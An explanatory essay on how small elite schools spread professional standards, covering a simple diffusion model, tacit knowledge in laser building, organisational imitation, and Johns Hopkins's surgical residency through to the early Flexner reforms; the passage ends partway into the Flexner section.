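# Small elite training institutions and the spread of professional standards

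## How training a few people could change a whole profession

Reformers have sometimes tried to change a profession by training a small group of people far more thoroughly than is usual in the profession, then helping them into jobs where they will teach, hire or inspect others. If the plan works, practitioners who never attended the original school end up working the way it taught. The best-known example is the Johns Hopkins medical school in Baltimore, whose graduates carried its methods into other American medical schools. Economists, lawyers, fighter pilots and nuclear engineers have tried similar plans. The approach has drawn new interest because few people are yet competent at AI evaluation, which involves testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards work.

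The reformers hope to spread a professional standard, which is a way of doing the work that practitioners accept as the minimum for competent practice, whether or not a law requires it. For example, surgeons would scrub before operating even if no law mentioned it. Diffusion is the spread of a practice from those who first use it to people who had no part in creating it.

Mass training, published guidelines and regulation are more obvious ways to raise a professional standard than training a small elite. Mass training quickly gives a little instruction to as many practitioners as possible, but most of them return to jobs where they teach nobody and their seniors still work in the old way. Published guidelines cost even less and can reach everyone, but they work only if readers can learn the practice from a written description. Regulation compels people who would never have volunteered, but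 it needs inspectors who can recognise good work, and somebody has to train them. Training a small elite is slower at the start than any of these, and the group may share mistakes that its pupils will copy along with everything else. In practice, reformers tend to mix the methods, which makes it hard to say afterwards which of them raised the standard.

### The steps

The school first selects a cohort, the group it admits to a programme together. It looks for people who can learn the work and will go on to influence others. A gifted student who plans to practise alone in a small town may do a great deal of good there, but would do little to change the profession.

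The cohort then works for months or years beside people who already do the job well and who correct mistakes as they happen. The length of this immersion matters less than the chance to try, fail and try again in front of someone who can recognize good work.

Besides training people well, the strategy depends on placing graduates in posts with authority, which many excellent schools do not do. These are jobs whose holders can train, hire, inspect or set rules for other practitioners, such as head of department, squadron training officer or safety inspector. The graduates then train pupils of their own, some of whom become teachers in turn. The chain of teachers and pupils through which a practice passes from one generation to the next is called a training lineage.

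A small school usually has to rely on others to enforce a standard. Enforcement means any penalty for ignoring the standard, such as the loss of a licence, funding, insurance or reputation. It may rest on accreditation, which is formal recognition by an outside body that a school, programme or auditor meets a stated standard, or on licensing, a legal rule that only people with a stated qualification may do the work. A school with twenty pupils cannot impose either, but it can supply the accrediting body with members and with a working example to cite when other schools protest that the standard is impossible.

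### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows why placement matters so much. Let *G* be the number of people in one generation who practise the standard faithfully. Some share of them, *a*, get a post in which they train others. Each of those trains *k* people, and a share *f* of the people so trained keep to the standard. The next generation is then

*G*(next) = *G* × *a* × *k* × *f*

If half of a school's 20 graduates become teachers (*a* = 0.5) and each trains six people (*k* = 6), they train 60 people in total. If 80% of those people keep the standard (*f* = 0.8), the next generation has 48. Each generation is 0.5 × 6 × 0.8 = 2.4 times the size of the last, so the one after that has about 115. If only 15% of graduates become teachers (*a* = 0.15), the factor falls to 0.72 and the practice eventually dies out, even though the school teaches just as well. With these values of *k* and *f*,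 the practice grows only if *a* is above 1/4.8, or about 0.21, which means roughly one graduate in five has to become a teacher.

The same formula gives a rough comparison with mass training. If a short course reaches 1,000 practitioners, only 2 per cent of whom ever train anyone, and *k* and *f* stay the same (a generous assumption), the factor is 0.096.

| Generation | 20 graduates, *a* = 0.5 | 20 graduates, *a* = 0.15 | 1,000 trainees, *a* = 0.02 |
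|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 | 14 | 96 |
| 3 | 115 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 276 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 664 | 5 | 0 |
| All five | 1,123 | 58 | 1,106 |

All these numbers are invented for illustration, but two points from the table hold more widely. First, the small school overtakes the mass course on total numbers only in the fifth generation, so it is probably the wrong choice for a reformer who needs results in five years. Second, enlarging the first cohort helps less than improving placement. Doubling the intake of the school with a factor of 0.72 only delays its decline by about two generations.

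The formula omits several factors. A profession has a limited number of teaching posts, so *a* must fall as the lineage fills them. Enforcement can raise *f*, because people now face penalties for letting the standard slip, but it also spreads the standard to practitioners whom no graduate taught, and the formula does not count them. The formula also works the same way whether the practice is good or bad.

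Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted a related but more elaborate model, based on equations from the study of epidemics, to data on the spread of Feynman diagrams. Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced this technique for organising calculations in particle physics in the late 1940s. The researchers went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954, and of the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959, and counted the authors who used the diagrams. The model's basic reproductive number is the average number of new adopters that one adopter produces over a career in a population that does not yet know the technique. It corresponds to *a* × *k* × *f* above and has the same threshold, so the idea spreads if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

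In the version of the model that fitted best, the average estimate was about 15 for the United States, 25 for the Soviet Union and 65 for Japan. The simplest version gave about 7, 6 and 17, so the exact values are unreliable. Japan came first in every version, which Bettencourt and colleagues attributed to how well its physicists had organised after the war. They also found that the numbers were high mainly because adopters could teach the technique for decades, and much less because they won converts quickly. For a reformer, this supports creating long-term posts.

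Their study also shows how a person in authority can stop a practice from spreading. J. Robert Oppenheimer held up Dyson's recruiting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for several weeks, until the physicist Hans Bethe intervened. In Moscow, Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his influential seminar and told one interested student that chasing such fashions was "immoral". In the study's equations, a large group of sceptics has the same effect as vaccination. Age also mattered, as over 80 per cent of the early adopters in each country were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers.

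When Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the best version of the model, they kept only solutions in which the diagrams had the higher reproductive number, because the diagrams were already known to have prevailed. The fit therefore cannot count as a prediction of that outcome. The number of young physicists was also growing fast, with American graduate enrolment doubling about every six years, and a technique that students pick up will look very contagious when the number of students is rising that quickly.

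### Why a written description may not be enough

The argument for training twenty people at great expense is that even a good manual leaves out tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people use but either can't explain or don't realise they need to explain.

*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Collins (1974), gives an unusually clear example of expertise spreading through personal contact. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure when other laboratories could not get past about half of that. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he asked their members where they had learned what they knew. Several had tried to build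 the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who came from one. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period.

An interview many years later, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), describes one cause of failure. A builder who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Builders who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up beside the electrode, whether or not they knew what it was for.

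Visits did not always work either. According to Collins, the people who had built the lasers did not fully understand them, so they could not point out everything that mattered and sometimes insisted on details that did not. One source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both lasers worked perfectly well. Teaching of this kind also takes a lot of the teacher's time. One of the inventors lost a full year of development to conferences and lectures, which suggests that *k* has an upper limit.

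The articles left out some knowledge that could have been written down. Competing laboratories answered questions but volunteered little, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. The most generous British source was a government laboratory so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from helping them. The written record also improved. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the first group to follow it began by telephoning its authors and then changed the electrode material. Once somebody has worked out that the lead must be short, they can pass it on in one sentence. For a profession, this suggests that at least part of the advantage of personal training is temporary, and lasts until practitioners learn what they should have written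 down.

It was also easy to tell whether the laser worked, and many professions lack such a clear test. Physics Today records Collins's remark that the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke. When he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell whose worked, because the physicists themselves disagreed. A lineage of teachers and pupils can reliably pass on a skill when everyone can see failure, but when success is disputed, pupils may learn little more than their teacher's side of the argument.

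### Why organisations copy one another

A lineage explains how a practice reaches the people whom graduates taught, and those people's own pupils. Most of a profession is usually outside that lineage, so a full explanation also has to cover why hospitals, courts or companies that employ no graduates adopt the practice.

The most influential answer comes from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983. They observed that once organisations have formed a recognisable field, they grow more alike even while each is trying to change for its own reasons. They gave three causes. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government that funds it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the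 professions, as people with the same training and the same idea of proper work move between employers.

An elite school influences a profession most directly through normative pressure, because its graduates bring the standards they learned into their work. Other institutions can also imitate the school, and if its graduates reach a ministry or an accrediting body, they can make others follow its standards.

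Copying need not improve anything, though. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of the cases behind the theory, the New York public television station WNET. The Reagan administration had cut the government money the station relied on, and the station was under pressure to avoid offending its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, partly to make it look modern, and it came to resemble other broadcasters. This could have happened whether or not the new structure produced better television. Professions can also adopt the outward form of a standard without improving their work, and counting adopters will not show whether this has happened.

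### Evidence from attempts to build new fields

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) is the broadest survey of deliberate attempts to build up young fields. Muehlhauser wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how to help a young field of research grow. His main finding is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, including fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and conferences, and that these "often work".

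Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. He estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, much of it on a few small centres staffed by philosophers, theologians and other scholars. One of them, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of its founding in 1971. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent of schools did by 1984. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster, from about 4 per cent of the hospitals in a 1983 survey to 60 per cent in 1985, after a presidential commission published a model law. The body that accredits hospitals did not require such a committee, or an equivalent, until 1988, when most hospitals already had one.

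The bioethicists were a small group that changed a profession, but they fit the strategy only in part because they did not train most of the people who came to teach bioethics. Doctors had neglected the subject, so when medical schools began to require a course in it, a textbook by early members of the Kennedy Institute filled the gap. The textbook did much of what the laser case suggests people would have to do.

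Two other cases are relevant to particular steps. The lawyer Henry Manne, who brought economics into American legal education, ran a fellowship that paid for economics students to take a law degree, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts. That placement rate of 0.48 is close to the invented figure of 0.5 above, although someone who gets an academic post does not necessarily pass the approach on. The John A. Hartford Foundation set out to build up geriatric medicine in the United States, and by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid to train doctors and the people who taught them. It also worked with grantees to add questions on geriatrics to medical licensing examinations, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject.

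Muehlhauser also looked at two failures: cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought public support before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed established scientists in neighboring fields, who then tried to exclude them. He adds that both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful.

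This evidence for the strategy is only suggestive. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in 2016, and partly because good sources existed, which favours successful fields because people are more likely to write their histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but calls his work on the other fields quicker and more impressionistic; he wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes Manne's work. Nobody has counted the fellowships and centres that failed, so it is unclear how often the strategy works. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the money, but says this is hard to know.

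### Selection effects

Selection effects complicate every case, and they are worst for schools that choose their pupils well. A selection effect is the part of graduates' later success that comes from who was admitted rather than what the school taught them. For example, a programme might admit 20 of 400 applicants, and ten of those 20 might later run departments. If eight of the ten would have done so anyway, the programme added only two department heads.

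Choosing people who were already heading for powerful posts is an easy way for a reformer to raise *a*. If they arrive there with a different idea of competent work, the school has changed the profession, even if it hasn't improved anyone's career. But this selection makes the school's effect harder to judge, because its graduates might have become eminent even if it taught them nothing important. A better test than a list of eminent graduates is to compare graduates with applicants who narrowly missed admission or lost a lottery for places. Historical cases rarely allow either comparison. The next best test is whether practice changed first in the places where graduates went, and whether it changed at the same time in places they never reached.

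Timing can also make schools seem more influential than they are. Reformers tend to found them when demand for a new kind of practitioner is already rising, as the Hartford Foundation did when it saw how many Americans would soon be old. Some of the change that follows would have happened without the schools.

Five questions therefore apply to every attempt to change a profession in this way:

1. **Who was admitted?** The answer shows how much of the graduates' success they may have brought with them.
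2. **What did the programme teach that a person could not simply read?** If the answer is "very little", a good manual might have done as well for far less money.
3. **Where did graduates go, and with what authority?** This is the placement rate, *a*, together with the number of people whom each post allowed its holder to train.
4. **Why did others copy them?** Practitioners may have found that the new way worked better, or a funder or a licensing board may have left them no choice, and a practice that people adopt under pressure may survive in name only.
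5. **What would have happened anyway?** The best evidence comes from places that the graduates never reached, and from reforms that were already under way when the school opened.

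## How Johns Hopkins trained the teachers of American medicine

Around 1890, people in much of the United States could still become doctors after two or three winters of lectures. Many medical schools were businesses run by the local practitioners who taught in them. These schools depended on student fees, so they had little reason to reject applicants or fail students. A student at a weaker school could graduate without having worked in a laboratory or examined a patient, so a diploma was poor evidence of its holder's ability.

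Training after graduation was even less organised. A new graduate could practise with what he already knew or apprentice himself to an older doctor (Slama and Silbergleit, *William Stewart Halsted*, 2016). No rules governed the apprenticeship, which ended when the pupil ran out of money or thought he had nothing more to learn. Surgeons had a particular reason not to teach, since the pupil might open a practice nearby. A few graduates won a year or two as junior hospital doctors and then, if their families could pay, visited the great clinics of Germany and Austria. William Halsted, the New York surgeon who later ran surgery at Johns Hopkins, had done both by 1880.

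### The hospital and the school

Johns Hopkins, a Baltimore merchant and banker, died in 1873 and left seven million dollars for a university, a hospital and an orphanage for Black children. The hospital opened in 1889 and the medical school in 1893. John Shaw Billings, the army surgeon who had planned the hospital, gave an address at its opening that leaves little doubt that the medical school was meant to influence others. In *The Plans and Purposes of the Johns Hopkins Hospital*, Billings (1889) said that existing schools would produce all the doctors the country needed, but that physicians wanted an example to point to when they argued about how a medical school should work. The new school would admit only students with a sound general education and teach them in the laboratory before they saw patients. He ranked the hospital's future discoveries below the investigators it would produce,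 "who will spread the influence of such training far and wide".

Billings also claimed that some of the best medical schools had already changed in response to the Hopkins plans, and that some of the newest hospitals had copied them. He was speaking to citizens whose support he wanted, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, a simple comparison of American schools before and after 1893 would miss some of Hopkins's influence.

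The medical school nearly failed to open. Its money was to come mainly from railway shares, which stopped paying dividends in the late 1880s. *Saving the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine* (Fischer, 2023) describes how Mary Elizabeth Garrett, a railway heiress, rescued it. She and three friends raised $100,000, half of it her own money, and offered it on condition that the school admit women on the same terms as men. The board accepted reluctantly. Two more years of fundraising failed to produce the further $500,000 the school needed, so Garrett gave another $300,000 on the condition that every student have completed four years of college, including botany, chemistry and physics, and be able to read French and German. William Osler, the professor of medicine, wrote that he would not have been admitted under these requirements.

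Billings had hoped in 1889 for an entry standard only a little below a bachelor's degree, so the idea did not start with Garrett. But the board accepted her terms because it needed the money, and the school might otherwise have opened with a less strict rule. The first class had 18 students, three of them women.

These students spent their first two years largely in laboratories, under scientists whom the university had recruited from outside Baltimore. In the later years they worked on the wards. Osler adapted the English clerkship, in which students take a patient's history, perform the examination and simple tests, and defend their conclusions to a senior doctor at the bedside. Most students learn to hear a heart murmur only beside someone who already can, even if they have read a description of one. Even at Hopkins, students learned from books as well as in person. Osler's 1892 textbook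 reached far more students than his wards could.

### Halsted's residency

In a residency, a doctor who has finished medical school learns a specialty by working in a hospital under supervision. Osler started the first one at Hopkins, and Halsted soon followed with one in surgery. Historians have given Halsted's much more attention, partly because so many of its residents became prominent.

*The Churchill “Rectangular” Residency Program Transformed Surgical Education* (Delman and Lovasik, 2026) describes how Halsted narrowed each group of trainees. Eight interns entered each year with a job guaranteed for one year. Halsted kept four for the next stage, and only one eventually became chief resident, a post he held until Halsted judged him ready to leave. If the intake stayed at eight throughout Halsted's 33 years in charge, about 260 men entered the program and 17 became chief resident.

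According to Slama and Silbergleit, residents were unmarried men who lived in the hospital and were always on call. The women whom Garrett had got into the school therefore could not train in its most famous department. A junior assistant learned to look after patients, and then to operate, mostly from a man one or two steps above him. As he rose, he did harder operations with less supervision, and was also expected to do research. The chief resident ran the surgical service, oversaw the training of everyone below him, and sometimes chose whom to promote. The chief resident therefore left Hopkins having already done much of the work of a department head, which a course for surgeons would not normally teach.

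Accounts differ on how long the training should last. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Antiseptic procedures debut at Johns Hopkins Hospital* says Halsted believed it should take a set period. But the committee whose report Delman and Lovasik quote expected the senior assistants to remain "for an indefinite period", and most descriptions of the system match this.

Halsted taught a slow, careful way of operating. Surgeons had needed to work fast before anaesthesia, and the habit persisted after it was no longer necessary. According to the Johns Hopkins Medical Archives' *William Stewart Halsted*, he insisted on strict precautions against infection, gentle handling of tissue, fine silk stitches and complete closure of the wound where possible. In 1890 he had the Goodyear company make thin rubber gloves for a nurse, Caroline Hampton, whose skin reacted badly to the disinfectant. His pupils improved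 on this in 1896, when his resident Joseph Bloodgood and others began to wear gloves routinely to prevent infection.

In *The training of the surgeon*, an address at Yale, Halsted (1904) said he wanted the system to produce "surgeons of the highest type" who would draw able young people into surgery and spend their lives raising its standards. He had already been running this kind of training lineage for about 15 years.

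### Did addiction shape the pyramid?

Halsted became addicted to cocaine in 1884, when he and his colleagues tested it on themselves as a local anaesthetic. Doctors at a sanatorium in Rhode Island gave him morphine to wean him off it, and he remained dependent on morphine for the rest of his life. William Welch, the Hopkins pathologist, brought him to Baltimore to restart his career in the laboratory.

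Some writers on the history of surgery argue that Halsted shaped the residency partly to hide his addiction. With so many capable assistants, good results did not depend on his being well, or even present. When he disappeared for five or six months in 1895–96, Bloodgood and Harvey Cushing, later famous as a brain surgeon, kept the service going. The other founding professors at Hopkins did not build rigid pyramids. Several of Osler's residents had keys to his house to use his library, but Halsted kept his residents at a distance. Deryl Hart, a former resident who later started the surgical programme at Duke University, named Halsted's addiction and his years of study in Europe as the two greatest influences on the system, but did not explain how the addiction had shaped it.

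The evidence that Halsted's cocaine addiction shaped his training system is circumstantial, and much of the system has a simpler origin. Halsted had seen ranks of assistants in German clinics years before he first used cocaine. The Hopkins committee quoted by Delman and Lovasik also recommended first and eventually second assistants in medicine, surgery and gynaecology, so the ranks were hospital policy. At most, the addiction can explain why surgery had so many juniors and why Halsted delegated so much to them. Delegating could have protected him and still been excellent teaching for them.

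Hospitals that wanted to copy Halsted faced much the same difficulty as the laser builders Collins interviewed, who could not tell which details of a working machine mattered. Hopkins had an unusually large endowment and could keep many junior doctors in the building. Other hospitals had to find out for themselves whether they needed as many.

### Counting the lineage

Sources agree that Halsted trained 17 chief residents but differ on what became of them, mostly because the sources counted different things.

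| What was counted | Number | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Chief residents who became professors of surgery | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| Chief residents who founded similar residencies elsewhere | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| Chief residents who became professors of any rank or surgeons in chief | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| Assistant residents who held academic titles | 46 of 55 | 84% |

The figure of seven seems to cover only full professors. Imber's *Genius on the Edge*, a biography of Halsted, gives twelve, which includes associate and assistant professors and surgeons in chief. Delman and Lovasik's count of eleven who founded residencies is the most useful here because founding a residency means training other people. As shares of the graduates, all three figures are well above the one in five required for growth in the first section's invented example, although that threshold would change if each graduate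 trained fewer people or taught them less faithfully.

The assistant residents did not finish the programme, yet a larger share of them than of the men who did are listed with academic titles. "Academic title" could cover a part-time lecturer, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the figure suggests that much of the spread of professional standards came through men who left Halsted's programme before finishing it.

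Cushing and George Heuer took Halsted's training method to other hospitals. Cushing went to the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston in 1912 and set up a residency there. Heuer, the thirteenth chief resident, took the chair of surgery in Cincinnati in 1922 and brought other Hopkins surgeons with him, including Mont Reid and Nick Carter. Local surgeons fought his use of a public ward for private patients, which one called an immorality to the taxpayer. The dispute ended only after a new private pavilion was built. Heuer could not pay for as many juniors as Halsted had, so he ran a smaller version of the program, which became the form most other hospitals could afford to follow. He met similar resistance when he moved to New York Hospital in 1932.

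Halsted's training method also reached California through Reid, whose chief resident in Cincinnati had been H. Glenn Bell. Bell helped Howard Naffziger, who became head of surgery at the University of California in 1929, to build a residency there on Halsted's pattern, according to the Naffziger Society's account of the department. Bell took over the department in 1947 and raised the standard of general surgery in the state. About two-thirds of the people who trained in Cincinnati during the programme's first 25 years held faculty posts, so the share of trainees who went on to teach stayed high for at least one more generation.

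But residencies of Halsted's type spread slowly. When Heuer reached Cincinnati in 1922, Cushing's was the only other one outside Baltimore. If that is right, most of the eleven founders started theirs after that year, in which Halsted died, more than three decades after he took charge.

Carter's survey of Halsted's trainees, published in 1952 for the centenary of Halsted's birth, calls for some caution. Carter belonged to the lineage himself, and surgeons who had spent a decade or more in the system had every reason to think it important. The claim in *Genius on the Edge* that virtually every academic surgeon can trace a line of teachers back to Halsted is less impressive than it sounds, because a surgeon has many teachers and each of them had many more. After a few generations, almost everyone will have some link to any prominent department, whether or not its methods survived.

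Fewer comparable figures are available for Halsted's colleagues. Osler had only five residents in about 15 years, and they stayed between 15 months and seven years. Of these, Thomas McCrae became professor of medicine at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, and Rufus Cole became the first director of the Rockefeller Institute's hospital in New York. Welch's influence may have been wider than Halsted's or Osler's, but it's harder to measure because many people came to his laboratory as visitors. He trained Simon Flexner, who led the Rockefeller Institute, and George Whipple, the first dean of the medical school at Rochester.

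### What other hospitals kept

Halsted's pyramid was never widely used, according to Sealy's *Halsted is dead* (1999). Residency programmes kept Halsted's principles of education, but Sealy thought that by 1999 they could no longer offer the most important element, responsibility for patients that grows until the resident acts as the surgeon. Training like Halsted's also reached few surgeons for decades. Delman and Lovasik point out that in the early twentieth century, general practitioners with one year of hospital training still did most American operations.

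Change came faster once professional bodies began to penalise hospitals and surgeons that fell short. In 1936 a committee led by Evarts Graham, head of surgery at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a national board to certify surgeons. Candidates would need at least three years of training after an internship. The committee took this length from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rather than from Hopkins. In 1937 the American College of Surgeons inspected 270 hospitals that offered surgical training. It fully approved 89, provisionally approved 46 and rejected 135. It published the results, and young surgeons soon preferred the approved programmes.

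Under these rules, a man dropped from a pyramid residency after a year or two could not qualify. Edward Churchill, who ran one of the surgical services at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, told colleagues in 1940 that "half a surgical training is about as useful as half a billiard ball". He proposed a "rectangular" residency, which cut the yearly intake from six to four but let everyone admitted stay for five years and finish. The war delayed it, and the first class to go through the full scheme entered in 1946. Five such classes would produce 20 fully trained surgeons, three more than Halsted produced in his career. Other programmes had tried rectangular residencies earlier, but Churchill's and Harvard's reputations helped make the model respectable, and most hospitals adopted it after the war.

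Graham learned surgery in Chicago and Churchill in Boston, neither of them under Halsted, and Churchill had seen the German system and disliked it. Surgeons outside Halsted's lineage therefore did much to shape the national standard for surgical training. They took graduated responsibility from his model and rejected other parts of it. Medical schools were just as selective about Garrett's conditions. Fischer quotes the surgeon Sherwin Nuland's observation that the schools which later modelled themselves on Hopkins adopted its high standards but had no interest in admitting women on equal terms.

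Churchill also wanted a department in which no single surgeon's methods dominated. Halsted's treatment of breast cancer shows why that might matter.

### The radical mastectomy

In the 1880s Halsted began to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit in one piece. He reasoned that the disease spread outwards gradually, so a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove all of it. In 1894 he reported that the cancer had returned at the site of the operation in only three of his first 50 patients, while leading European surgeons had reported such returns in more than half of theirs. Many of these women had large tumours, and they benefited from keeping the wound free of cancer.

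But a clean scar did not show that the patient would live longer. Halsted published further results in 1907, in a paper that one medical journal's *Literary Note* (1907) called "remarkable" before it appeared. About three in four patients whose lymph nodes were free of cancer were alive after five years, compared with fewer than one in ten of those in whom it had spread furthest. These results could support operating earlier and more widely. They were equally consistent with the idea that survival depended mainly on whether the cancer had already spread through the body, in which case removing more tissue from the chest would not help. Without a comparison group, the figures could not show which explanation was right.

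Halsted's pupils helped spread his radical mastectomy. According to the Johns Hopkins Medical Archives, many of his residents went on to lead surgical departments, where they promoted his techniques and his form of training. Some wanted to remove even more tissue. As early as 1898, Halsted reported that Cushing had cleared tissue from inside the chest in three patients whose cancer had returned, and Halsted expected to do the same in some first operations. Surgeons everywhere could also read about his operation and a very similar one that Willy Meyer published in New York in 1894. Still, a resident who learned the radical mastectomy from his chief, and depended on that chief for promotion, was badly placed to doubt it. The operation remained the standard American treatment for breast cancer for most of a century. It left women with a hollowed chest, and often with a stiff or permanently swollen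 arm.

Some surgeons had doubts. Geoffrey Keynes in London treated women with smaller operations and radium from the 1920s, and George Crile Jr. in Cleveland campaigned against the radical operation from the 1950s. In 1971 the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, a network of North American hospitals led by the Pittsburgh surgeon Bernard Fisher, finally began testing the radical operation in a randomised trial known as B-04. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups are alike in other respects.

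The trial divided 1,079 women whose armpit nodes felt normal into three groups. The first had the radical mastectomy. The second had a total mastectomy, which removes the breast but leaves the muscles and nodes, followed by radiotherapy. The third had a total mastectomy alone, and surgeons removed the nodes later only if cancer appeared in them. Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed to contain cancer, had either the radical mastectomy or a total mastectomy with radiotherapy.

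Fisher and colleagues published the 25-year results in 2002 and found no significant difference in survival. Among women with normal-feeling nodes, the death rate after total mastectomy with radiotherapy was 1.08 times the rate after the radical operation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.28). For total mastectomy alone, the ratio was 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23). Among women whose nodes seemed cancerous, the ratio for total mastectomy with radiotherapy was 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27). These intervals are consistent with a modest advantage for the radical operation, but not with the large one that generations of surgeons had assumed.

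The findings on lymph nodes count heavily against Halsted's theory. About 40 per cent of the women in the first group had cancer in nodes that had felt normal. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, a similar share of those treated by total mastectomy alone must have had it. Yet fewer than one in five women in the total mastectomy group later needed their nodes removed, and as a group they lived as long as the others.

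The surgeons who followed Halsted were more at fault than he was, since nobody in medicine used randomised trials in his lifetime. By the middle of the century they were seeing smaller tumours and had learned how to run such trials, but they still treated the question as closed. Halsted's careful handling of tissue and his mastectomy had spread through the same people, with the same authority. Surgeons could see the benefit of careful handling within days, in wounds that healed cleanly, but to judge the mastectomy they had to follow hundreds of women for years and compare them with women treated differently.

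### What Hopkins can take credit for

Hopkins was unusually selective. It required its medical students to have a college degree and two foreign languages when many schools required very little, so they were already among the best educated young people in the country, and often among the richer ones. Halsted's residency then selected among them again at each stage, and much of the work was unpaid, which favoured men with money. A chief resident who later held a chair had passed so many rounds of selection that he might well have gained one without the Hopkins training.

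Most of Halsted's assistant residents also found academic positions, although they had less of his training than the chief residents and had lost the competition for the top post. This makes it harder to believe that the long final stage of the pyramid was what produced professors. Two or three years at Hopkins may have taught the assistants enough, the Hopkins name may have helped them get hired, or men of this kind may have done well wherever they trained. The surviving counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

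Other medical schools had started to reform before Hopkins admitted a student. In 1871, two years before Johns Hopkins died, Harvard introduced a three-year course with laboratory work and proper examinations, and accepted the sharp fall in enrolment that followed. The University of Pennsylvania opened its own teaching hospital in 1874 and moved to a three-year course in 1877. Michigan had run a university hospital since 1869, had admitted women to medicine since 1870 and required four years of study from 1890. Billings's remark about influence exerted in advance might explain some changes of the 1880s, but can't explain Harvard's. Hopkins also recruited staff from these schools, including Osler from Pennsylvania and John Jacob Abel, its first pharmacologist, from Michigan.

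Longer courses and more laboratory work were probably coming to the leading American schools with or without Hopkins. Its own contribution was to combine a high entry standard, university laboratories, ward teaching and residencies in one place, with enough money to make them work. This gave later reformers a complete example, and Flexner (1910), in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, used it as the model for judging other schools. The case for Hopkins's influence is strongest for the surgical residency, because several hospitals started one when a particular Hopkins surgeon, or one of his pupils, arrived.

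Even at the height of its reputation, Hopkins could not establish a speciality just by training able people in it. *Atlantic Conjunctures in Anglo-American Neurology* (Casper, 2008) follows Lewis Weed's attempts to create a department of neurology there between 1919 and 1942. Weed was a former student of Cushing who became dean of the medical school. Promising British neurologists and psychiatrists came to work in the Hopkins psychiatric clinic for a few weeks to a year, then went home and strengthened the field in Britain. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Weed little until the late 1930s, and the economic crisis of 1929 discouraged other donors. Hopkins did not open a full department of neurology until 1969.

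## The Flexner Report, foundation money and licensing

In 1904, eleven years after the Johns Hopkins medical school opened, only four of the 162 medical schools in the United States required applicants to have two years of college. Most accepted a high school diploma or less. Few schools that depended on fees had copied Johns Hopkins's stricter standards, although anyone could visit and see them in practice. By 1923 about half the schools were gone, and most states required new doctors to have attended college to get a license. These figures come from *Medical education reforms and the origins of the rural physician shortage* (Moehling et al., 2020).

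The pressure came from the doctors' national association, the state governments, and foundations that Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller had set up. They acted within a few years of one another and often through the same people, so their effects are hard to separate.

### The first ratings

The American Medical Association (AMA) created a Council on Medical Education in 1904 to inspect medical schools and raise their standards. Most of the council's members were academics, and they measured every school against the university model that Hopkins had taken furthest. *Reporting versus Reputation* (Andrews, 2022) describes the council's 1906 inspections, in which a school could earn up to ten points in each of ten categories, including its laboratories, its hospital teaching, its entrance requirements and whether the teachers ran it for profit. Of 160 American schools, 81 scored at least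 70 out of 100, which the council considered acceptable. Another 47 scored between 50 and 70 and needed to improve, and 32 failed.

According to Andrews, the council published only these totals, so a student choosing a school could not look up its grade. Moehling and colleagues, however, date the first published ratings to 1907. In either case, schools were closing before Abraham Flexner visited any of them, and their number fell from 162 in 1906 to 140 in 1909. The number of new graduates fell from 5,747 in 1904 to 4,515 in 1909, with the sharpest drop between 1906 and 1907.

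The AMA did not feel free to attack medical schools openly, so it turned to the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which could do so.

### Flexner's visits

The foundation's trustees approved a study in November 1908 and gave the work to Flexner, who was not a doctor. He had run a preparatory school in Louisville and written a critical book about American colleges. He had taken his first degree at Hopkins, where his brother Simon had trained under Welch.

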